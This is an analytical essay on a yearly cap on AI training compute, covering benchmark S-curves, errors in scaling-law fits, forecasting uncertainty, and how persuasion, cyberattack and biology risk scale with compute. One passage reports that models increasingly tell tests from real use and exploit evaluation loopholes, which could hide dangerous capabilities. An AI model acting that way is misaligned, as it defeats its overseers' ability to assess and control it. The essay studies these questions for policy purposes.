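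Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose 30 percentage points in about four months and another 32 in six weeks, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The odds (the share solved divided by the share failed) grew more steadily, about 86-fold in the first period and 3.9-fold in the second, roughly tripling every month in both. If a score follows an S-curve over time, its odds grow by a constant factor each month. Three scores from two developers can't establish a trend, but they are compatible with steady growth in an underlying ability.

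The score also depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, a gain of 37 points with no change in training compute. The foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models.

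FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematical problems, shows a similar rise over a longer period. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score was about 5 per cent at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. But these scores are for different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, so the corrections could explain some of the rise, though hardly most of it.

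With so few problems, scores near the bottom of the scale are also unreliable. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 50 problems would solve none of them about 60 per cent of the time. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, so scores on it will not show further improvement. And since developers keep their training compute secret, neither rise can show how capability depends on that compute.

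### What an index smooths out

While individual scores shot up, the ECI kept rising at a fairly steady pace. Combining many benchmarks smooths the result partly because they differ in difficulty, so their scores rise steeply at different times. Models near the top of one test are often only starting to make progress on a harder one. Random errors on separate tests also partly cancel out. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite research in which combining dozens of benchmarks gave clearer trends, even though single tasks were hard to predict.

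The same smoothing can hide a sudden gain in one dangerous ability, which is what a regulator most needs to know about. If an index were a plain average of 40 benchmarks, the entire rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 would add only 2.3 points to it. A sudden gain in the ability to break into computer networks might add as little, or nothing if no benchmark covered it. The ECI is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it still combines many abilities into one number.

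A smooth index is also compatible with the theory, summarised in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), that models learn separate skills suddenly, starting with those that occur most often in the training data. The index also depends on which tests it includes. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) suggests that as one benchmark stops distinguishing between models, another becomes more informative. An index that keeps old tests too long would then miss current progress, while one that replaces them often depends on the judgement of whoever picks the new ones.

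### What this means for a yearly allowance

If jumps come from S-shaped scores, a lower allowance makes them smaller. Suppose a score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute and would take a year to rise from 10 to 90 per cent without a cap. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year. Under the example cap, the same rise takes 21 months. If a new model comes out every six months, the largest possible gain from one model to the next falls from 50 points to 31. Even if training compute stopped growing, better methods would keep the largest gain at 22 points. The cap also gives more time after the first weak signs, since going from 1 to 50 per cent takes 22 months instead of about a year.

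If some jumps happen within a single training run, increasing compute in smaller steps from one model to the next won't make those jumps smaller. If chance also affected which runs jumped, a safe result from one model would be weak evidence that the next model trained with the same compute was safe. If a tenth of runs at some level acquired a dangerous ability, and five developers each trained one model at that level, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one model had it.

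An allowance therefore works better when combined with capability tests. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and generally letting further evaluation determine which safeguards those models need. Those evaluations would give earlier warning if they had enough questions to detect success rates well below 1 per cent, and if developers also reported the probability their models assigned to correct answers.

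Researchers could tell a real jump from a scoring effect by training models with the same data and methods at closely spaced levels of compute, using several random seeds at each level. They would score each answer as right or wrong and also record the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If the probabilities rose smoothly and predicted the jump in the right-or-wrong score, the jump would be a scoring effect. If the probabilities jumped at the same compute level for nearly every seed, the change would be in the models. If models at the same level split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with compute, the jump would probably reflect chance differences between training runs.

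Researchers would also need to analyse easy and hard questions separately, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that mixing them can create a false threshold. Another check, from *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), is to look for simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. Running the whole experiment at the frontier would be too expensive, but developers could save copies of a model throughout one large training run and apply most of the checks to them. This would not measure the variation between random seeds, which requires repeated runs.

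## How far the fitted curves can be extrapolated

Even if capability rises smoothly, forecasting it under a cap means extending fitted curves beyond the data used to fit them. The forecast can be wrong if the fitted constants are inaccurate, if the curve bends outside the range of the data, or if developers change their methods so that the same compute yields a different level of capability.

### Errors in the constants

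The early scaling laws differed on how to split extra compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result on two datasets and traced the discrepancy to three causes. The original calculation left out the compute used by a model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. The warm-up, the early part of training when the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. The optimiser's settings also needed tuning separately at each scale. With these corrections, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann and colleagues' "Chinchilla" law. Porian and colleagues also found that careful decay of the learning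 rate was not essential, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the discrepancy.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) studied the same puzzle by simulating the performance of 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, on the assumption that they followed the Chinchilla law. It then analysed the results as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the model can process. The exponent came out close to 0.73, even though the data followed the Chinchilla law. A straight line can therefore fit small models well and still have the wrong slope for large ones.

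Hoffmann and colleagues' constants had errors of their own. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 245 of the original measurements from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. They set aside five outliers, models trained on very little data for their size, and refitted the law to the rest:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The published constants fitted these measurements poorly, mostly because of rounding. Rounding the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 10¹¹ tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop too early and their confidence intervals far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably did fewer than 500.

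The refit gives a compute exponent of 0.178 instead of 0.154. After a thousandfold increase in compute, 29 per cent of the reducible loss remains with the higher exponent and 35 per cent with the lower one. But the two fits also disagree about the floor, which changes how much loss is reducible in the first place. The table compares the total loss each predicts at the best split between model size and data, using Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants:

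| Training compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann and colleagues | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.74 | 1.84 |

The fits almost coincide at 10²¹ FLOP, where there were data, and diverge beyond it. With the original constants, a developer under the example cap reaches a total loss of about 1.80 after five years. With the refit, no amount of compute would reach that loss, because the floor is 1.82. The floor is uncertain, because putting the five outliers back into the data raises it to 1.89 and the exponent to 0.196.

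These errors affect forecasts of loss much more than they affect the relative pace. With the original exponent, halving the reducible loss takes 9.8 years under the cap and 2.8 years without it. With the refitted exponent, it takes 8.4 years under the cap and 2.4 without it. The cap makes the wait 3.5 times as long with either exponent, because the cap doesn't change the exponent.

The relative pace does depend on how fast compute would grow without a cap, which is also an extrapolation. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its compute stock kept growing at its past rate, but that longer construction times would delay this to about 2035. If uncapped growth in research compute slowed from 5 to 3 times a year, the relative pace under a cap limiting growth in all research compute to 1.58 times a year would rise from 0.29 to 0.42.

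### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Correcting mistakes in the fitting doesn't remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including those for Llama 3, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Under the example cap, training compute takes almost six years to grow 14-fold and almost eleven to grow 146-fold.

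Part of that spread arises because the standard fitting procedure often stops before it finds the best fit. A more thorough search usually narrowed the spread. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error still differed 75-fold in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend using all the good fits to make forecasts.

Forecasts over such distances can still succeed. Marin, a project that develops language models openly, trained a series of models called Delphi with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance, based on runs with at most a three-hundredth of its compute, and the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the result. The models shared one training recipe, with rules for adjusting its settings as compute grew.

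The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends on how the curve is fitted. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts of the loss for the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit to the smaller runs was off by 0.149. The larger error is more than twice the gap of 0.06 that the original Chinchilla constants predict between the capped and uncapped developers after five years, though the two figures refer to different text. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that predictions of loss from compute also became inaccurate on Delphi when the curve was fitted to only the smallest models and used to predict many larger ones.

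Some flaws in fitting matter much less. A common shortcut for finding the best model size is to train models of several sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to their losses. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gives biased estimates even on data without noise. But for Llama 3, the resulting error in model size corresponded to only 6.5 per cent of the training compute.

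### Curves that bend

Changing the formula can alter a forecast as much as changing the constants. When fitted to Videau and colleagues' runs, the Chinchilla form implies that 33 per cent of the reducible loss remains after a thousandfold increase in compute, while their more flexible form implies 48 per cent. Because the two forms also give different estimates of the irreducible loss, their predictions of total loss diverge only when compute goes well beyond the range of the experiments.

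When data is limited, results also depart from the fitted curve, because the Chinchilla law doesn't account for repeated text. The law predicts that a larger model always does better on a fixed dataset, but a real model that is too large for its data may memorise it and do worse on other text. Newer formulas account for repetition, but researchers have tested them only a short way beyond the runs used to fit them. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested its formula on three runs that used twice the compute of the largest runs in its fit, and the predictions were good. A forecast for a doubling of compute would cover 18 months under the example cap and about five months without it.

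Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because its gains follow an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. Suppose one method can add at most 40 percentage points to a model's success rate and gets half of that gain after 10 units of compute. Another can add at most 80 points and gets half of its gain after 21 units. If both curves have a steepness of 1, each method adds 3.6 points after one unit. After two units, the gains are 6.7 and 7.0 points, and after 100 units they are 36 and 66.

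*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* could not determine the curve's ceiling with the compute available for its experiments, so it fitted only the middle of the curve. Slopes measured very early in training, or close to the ceiling, were lower and less predictable.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports the largest test, which used more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted its results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000 hours. Both runs used a training recipe chosen for its stability. The performance ceiling varied between recipes. For example, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Some methods that did better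 at small scale did worse at large scale, so a forecast can fail when a developer changes the recipe.

A curve fitted to one subject may also be of little use for predicting progress in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems improved both a Qwen and a Gemma model at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one model improved and the other got worse. A regulator who tracked only progress in mathematics could therefore misjudge progress in areas such as planning or cybersecurity.

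### A shift in what compute buys

The relation between compute and capability has changed in recent years. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. As far as outsiders can tell, training compute did not speed up to match, and OpenAI probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after initial training, but adds that more compute for initial training still helps.

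Such a change can be hard to see in total training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the model's total training compute by about a third, which is less than the example cap permits in a single year.

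Time horizons have accelerated even more than the ECI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 88.6 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent but would lengthen the recent doubling time only slightly. Under the proportional model, either research compute also began to grow faster, or each multiple of it began to produce about 2.2 times as many doublings in time horizon. The second would contradict the model's assumption that the relation between research compute and doublings stays constant.

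A tenfold increase in the time horizon takes 3.3 doublings. At the proportional rule's relative pace of 0.29, for a cap that covers experiments as well as training, the increase would take 6.3 years on the trend since 2019 and 2.8 years on the trend since 2024. The table adds the 0.63 that the same model gives for a cap on training runs alone. Its last row assumes that the extra speed since 2024 comes from sources a cap would not affect:

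| Uncapped trend | No cap | Cap on training and experiments | Cap on training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 1.8 years | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Doubling every 88.6 days, all slowed by the cap | 0.8 years | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Doubling every 88.6 days, extra speed unaffected | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |

In the last row, the relative pace under a cap on all research compute is 0.68 instead of 0.29. The relative pace is the same whichever of the disputed Chinchilla exponents is used, so the cause of the recent acceleration matters far more to a rule-maker than the choice of exponent.

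METR's measurements may not settle the matter, because METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. The faster trend covers only a short period, so it may not last. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

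### Building the uncertainty into a cap

A rule-maker could start from the capability growth it is willing to accept and work backwards. In the proportional model,

permitted compute growth = acceptable capability growth ÷ m

where both growth rates are in OOM a year and m is the OOM of time horizon gained for each OOM of research compute. If research compute grows fivefold a year, m is 0.80 on the trend since 2019 and 1.77 on the trend since 2024. Suppose the rule-maker will accept one doubling of the time horizon a year, or 0.30 OOM. Research compute could then grow 2.4 times a year with the lower value of m, but only 1.5 times with the higher one.

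An interval for m, unlike a single estimate, lets the rule-maker decide which mistake would be worse and set the cap accordingly. Someone more worried about fast progress than about lost benefits would choose 1.5. The interval may also show that no cap on compute can meet the target. If the extra speed since 2024 does not depend on compute, the time horizon would still grow 4.8-fold per year with no growth in research compute.

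Short review periods reduce how far the curves have to be extrapolated. The example cap lets training compute grow 1.6-fold in one year, 2.5-fold in two and tenfold in five, so an annual review would keep growth in the total within the twofold range that researchers have tested for data-limited training. Compute for reinforcement learning could still grow much faster than the total while it remained a small part of it, so regulators would have to track it separately. A short review period protects less against changes in the relation between compute and capability, because methods can change at any time.

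Measurements of capability could then correct the allowance:

next year's compute growth = this year's compute growth × acceptable capability growth ÷ measured capability growth

with all growth again in OOM. Suppose the rule-maker relied on the trend since 2019 and permitted 2.4-fold growth, but the recent trend was the right one. The time horizon would grow 4.7-fold in the first year instead of doubling. The formula would then reduce permitted compute growth to about 1.5 times a year, which would bring capability growth back to one doubling.

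This correction comes after the models exist. In the example, the time horizon has already grown more than the fourfold intended for the first two years combined. A slower second year cannot undo that growth, and developers cannot recall a model after they publish its parameters or someone steals them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Developers would also have a reason to keep scores low if high scores reduced their allowance.

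Registering forecasts would answer part of this objection. Before each large run, a developer could register the loss and test results it expected, as Marin did for Delphi, and pause if results during training were much better than forecast. This would work better for loss than for abilities, because benchmark scores are harder to predict and many gains arrive after pretraining. The rule-maker could also withhold part of each year's allowance until developers had tested the previous year's models.

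As Caputo explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities and must keep the threshold and other criteria up to date. If the Commission revises them late, some models escape extra scrutiny for a time, whereas under a growth cap, a late revision could mean that a developer had already trained a model that the revised rule would have forbidden.

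### The measurements that would help most

Forecasts of loss would benefit most from a few runs much closer to the frontier and repeated runs to measure the effect of chance. The runs should also vary the ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that laws fitted to runs with a single ratio predicted loss poorly at other ratios. At those other ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 per cent of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50 per cent. For reinforcement learning, developers would need to continue some runs until progress levelled off, since shorter runs leave the ceiling uncertain.

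Neither kind of data would explain the recent acceleration, which accounts for most of the range between 1.0 and 6.3 years. Developers could investigate it by training several models with the same current methods but different amounts of compute, then measuring their time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues made this kind of comparison with models from 2024 and found that ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. If the same increase now multiplied it by much more, compute would have become more effective, and a cap would slow much of the recent progress. If the factor were still about 2.8 but every model had a longer time horizon than its 2024 equivalent, the acceleration would have come from better methods. Developers could then test whether a cap on experiments would slow those improvements by training a second set of models with methods developed using less experimental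 compute. These tests would require tasks long enough to measure the best models, and developers would have to disclose how much compute they used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments.

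## Whether each tenfold increase in compute adds the same risk

Basing an allowance on a target for capability growth, such as one doubling of the time horizon a year, assumes that every doubling adds the same risk. That could be wrong even if capability rises steadily. An index such as the ECI measures which tasks a model can do, but harm also depends on whether those tasks were the missing part of something dangerous, how many people can use the model, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A ten-point rise in the index could add almost no risk from one starting level and a great deal from another.

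### Three possible risk curves

Consider five levels of effective compute, each ten times the last, and suppose that the odds of serious harm rise tenfold with each level. If harm is as likely as not at the third level, the probability at level n is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(3 − n))

This gives an S-shaped curve. The table compares it with two others, one that is linear in the logarithm of compute and one that has a single threshold between the second and third levels. All the numbers are hypothetical.

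| Level | Effective compute | S-shaped curve | Linear in log compute | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 91% | 75% | 99% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

On the S-shaped curve, four equal steps in compute add 8, 41, 41 and 8 percentage points of risk. On the linear curve, each step adds about 25 points, and with a threshold, one step adds all the risk.

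How much a cap lowers the risk depends on which curve is right and where on it the developer starts. If methods improve threefold a year with or without the cap, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year under the example cap and 1.2 without it. On the linear curve, one year of the cap lowers the probability by about 12 percentage points from almost any starting level. On the S-shaped curve, it lowers the probability from 13 to 4.5 per cent for a developer who starts at level 1, from 60 to 32 per cent at level 2, and only from 99 to 98 per cent at level 4. With a threshold, the cap makes a difference that year only if it keeps the developer from crossing the threshold.

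### Persuasion: small and fairly even steps

Of the possible harms, researchers have come closest to measuring such a curve for persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested messages from 24 language models on nearly 26,000 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic.

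The trend was steadier in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. Across four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase moved opinions by a further 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, or 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way. This is close to the linear curve, although the trend was too uncertain to establish among models that companies had fine-tuned with their own methods.

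If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points of persuasiveness, the example cap would slow the growth in persuasiveness by about 0.8 points a year. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, more than the cap would hold back in four years. The researchers also used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies, which made an 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

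AI has since overtaken expert persuaders, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and leading models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Models limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from how fast they could supply claims, which a cap on training compute would not restrict.

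In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. But when the researchers surveyed people again, typically ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no lasting effect on donations. So the harm from persuasive AI may depend more on how often people talk to it than on another tenfold increase in training compute.

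### Cyberattacks: steady progress towards a sudden success

A cyberattack resembles the threshold more closely, because an attacker who completes half the steps may gain nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced about two months later, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts.

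The average rose by 6 steps, but the number of complete attacks rose from zero. An attacker who fails can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. This calculation applies only if the target doesn't react, as in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts.

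AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Each success typically took GPT-6 Astra 43 hours and cost $429, compared with 15 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

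The test is still little guide to the chance of a successful attack on a real company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* cites a British official's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The results also can't be plotted against compute, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it used to train these models. They do show that attacks can go from never succeeding to always succeeding between successive models, so a cap might delay such a change without making it gradual.

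### Biology: little evidence about the shape

Knowledge is the easiest thing to test when assessing biological weapons risk, but it may no longer be what most limits a would-be attacker. On AISI's question sets, human experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models have far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone is not equal to the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory. If practical skill is the main obstacle, better answers to test questions add little risk until models can also teach that skill.

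*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2025), the British government's summary of the institute's work, reports that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. The randomised trial of novices published in February 2026 used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what later models add. A trial with models from a single period can also show at most how risk changes over a small range of training compute.

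An S-shaped curve is plausible for biological risk. Risk would rise steeply as models became able to guide a novice through the whole process, then level off because, as Fogelson and colleagues argue, a still better guide would add little. It could rise again if a new model helped with more dangerous agents. Developers' safety policies set thresholds for biological risk, with stricter safeguards once a model could help novices make known agents and again once it could help experts make new ones. These thresholds are practical for deciding on safeguards, but the risk doesn't necessarily jump at the same points.

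### Compute as a proxy for risk

Because risk grows with compute differently for different harms, training compute can be only a rough guide to risk. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They still defend it as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before training begins, cloud providers can help verify it, and small developers usually fall below the limit. Risk estimates and capability tests are better guides, but they are harder to produce and come later.

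Hooker argued in 2024 against using compute as a proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could soon become obsolete. Partly in response, Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds can be useful without measuring risk precisely. If a model trained with a lot of compute turns out to be harmless, its developer has gone through an unnecessary evaluation. A dangerous model trained with little compute would fall below the threshold, and they want other rules to cover it.

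This defence applies only partly to a growth cap, which restricts training before anyone has evaluated the model. Heim and Koessler allow precautionary measures triggered by compute, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. For a cap, that would mean letting a developer earn a larger allowance by showing that its next model was safe.

They also give better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and two reasons to raise it: evidence that models above it pose little risk, and a society that has become better at resisting attacks. No fixed rate of compute growth can take all of this into account.

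### When extra time is worth most

Slowing development reduces the total risk of reaching a given capability only if people use the extra time to make the models or the world safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger. State hazard is the monthly chance of catastrophe while a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. By itself, slower progress toward a given capability means more months of state hazard and the same step hazard.

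The AI Futures Project objects to fixed limits on compute because most of the time they gain comes early, when it thinks time is worth least. In Gan's scenario, as in Gan's model of research speed, development without restrictions takes 18 months, with 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. A limit that doubled the length of every stage would add 15 months to the first half and only three to the second. The scenario assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half.

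The same scenario also gives a reason to prefer gaining time early. Each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, a rate that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk. Suppose development stops for a month while safety research continues as usual, and then resumes along its old path. A pause at the start lowers the scenario's total hazard of 1.39 by about 0.11, but a pause halfway up the capability scale lowers it by only about 0.035. The later pause helps less because some of the danger has already passed and the world must live through the pause with a more dangerous model.

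A month at the halfway point would be worth as much as one at the start if safety research had become about twice as productive by then. The AI Futures Project's argument depends on such a gain, which is plausible if AI systems become good safety researchers. Early months are also less valuable if lessons from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones.

The AI Futures Project lists other arguments for acting early. While companies cannot keep their models secure, it may be better to spend time at a capability level where theft does less damage. Acting early would also give regulators practice, and a government that planned to wait might act too late or change its mind. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive limits would already be worthwhile.

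### Limits that tighten

If time is worth more at some levels than at others, a rule-maker could save most of the restraint for those levels. Suppose a developer must cross the four steps between the five levels, and methods improve threefold a year whatever happens to training compute. Without a cap, each step takes about 10 months. Under the example cap it takes 18, and if training compute stops growing it takes 25. Three schedules then require almost the same total time:

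| Step | Points of risk added on the S-shaped curve | Example cap throughout | No limit, then a freeze | Freeze for the middle two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 8 | 18 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| Level 2 to 3 | 41 | 18 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| Level 3 to 4 | 41 | 18 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| Level 4 to 5 | 8 | 18 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| Total | 98 | 71 months | 71 months | 71 months |

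Waiting until level 3 to tighten the limit would be a poor choice on this curve, because the probability of harm has already reached 50 per cent by then. Weighted by the risk each step adds, the average step takes about 18 months under either of the first two schedules and 23 months under the third. The late freeze works better if risk keeps rising steeply to the end, as it does in Gan's scenario. A rule-maker who doesn't know which curve is right can't assume that tightening the limit later is better.

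Limiting risk directly would avoid fixing the schedule in advance. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a maximum, perhaps 1 per cent a month. As models became more dangerous, a company would have to slow down or add safeguards to stay below the maximum. Companies would also benefit from precautions that don't count under a compute cap, such as using a less efficient but safer design. However, assessors would have to estimate something nobody has measured, under pressure from companies and perhaps from the government, whereas a compute limit leaves much less room for favouritism.

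Meeting a limit on risk could also take longer than a government is willing to wait. In Gan's scenario, the final model without safeguards would carry about 57 times the risk allowed by a ceiling close to the AI Futures Project's. Bringing it under the ceiling would take at least 17 months, even with all compute devoted to safety research. If that research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet the ceiling with a delay of only 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks a leader that halted would have roughly that long before China caught up.

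### The spread of a capability below the ceiling

A cap on the largest training runs does not stop others from reaching capabilities that the leaders already have. In 2024, CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given capability was falling about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, as chips and methods improved. At that rate, an organisation with a tenth of the leader's budget could match today's frontier in about 20 months, and one with a hundredth in about 40. The example cap would change these figures only if it also slowed improvements in chips or methods, or left followers with less to copy.

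The risk from one capability can therefore grow even while the most capable models barely improve. Suppose each organisation that has a dangerous model has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 2.5 per cent with five such organisations and 39 per cent with a hundred.

A cap would also keep the leaders closer to their followers. If a follower's budget stays constant, its effective compute grows about fourfold a year on CNAS's figures. If methods improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year under the example cap and 15-fold without it. A leader that starts with ten times the follower's effective compute would have about 24 times as much after five years under the cap, and more than 7,000 times as much without it. The smaller gap would reduce the concentration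 of power, but defenders who rely on having better AI than attackers would lose some of their advantage.

Capabilities spread even faster when developers publish a model's parameters, because users can then copy the model without training anything. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best of these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Users can also remove many of a published model's safeguards. These models can be cheap to use as well. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

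That gap is the time defenders have between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability without safeguards. A cap delays the first appearance, so defenders have longer to prepare for it, but the cap does not necessarily lengthen the gap. To lengthen the gap, a government would also need rules on the publication, theft and copying of models, including those below the compute ceiling.

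### What would show the shape of the curve

To measure how risk changes with compute, researchers would need models built with the same methods at four or more levels of compute, and tests that resemble real harm more closely than a capability index does. In biology, a randomised trial could give novices either no model or a model trained with one of several amounts of compute, then compare how much supervised, harmless laboratory work each group completed. In cybersecurity, the models could attack defended networks many times while researchers recorded the cost of the attacks and how often defenders caught them. The 2025 persuasion experiments already have much of the right design, but would need larger models, repeated conversations and follow-up surveys.

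The results should include odds as well as percentages. If success rises from 1 to 9 per cent with one tenfold increase in compute, a straight line predicts 17 per cent after the next, while multiplying the odds by the same factor again predicts about 50 per cent. Telling these forecasts apart in advance requires at least three points on the lower part of the curve, where successes are rare. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a hundred trials have a 37 per cent chance of producing no successes, so each level of compute would need about a thousand trials.

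Even good tests of what a model can do don't measure how often people will use it to cause harm. To measure that, regulators would need records of incidents and near misses that include which model was involved and how many people were using it. If a model's incidents per user fell over time, defences were probably improving faster than attackers were learning to use it. If incidents per user stayed level while the total rose, the cause would be that more people were using the model, which a cap on larger training runs does little to prevent.

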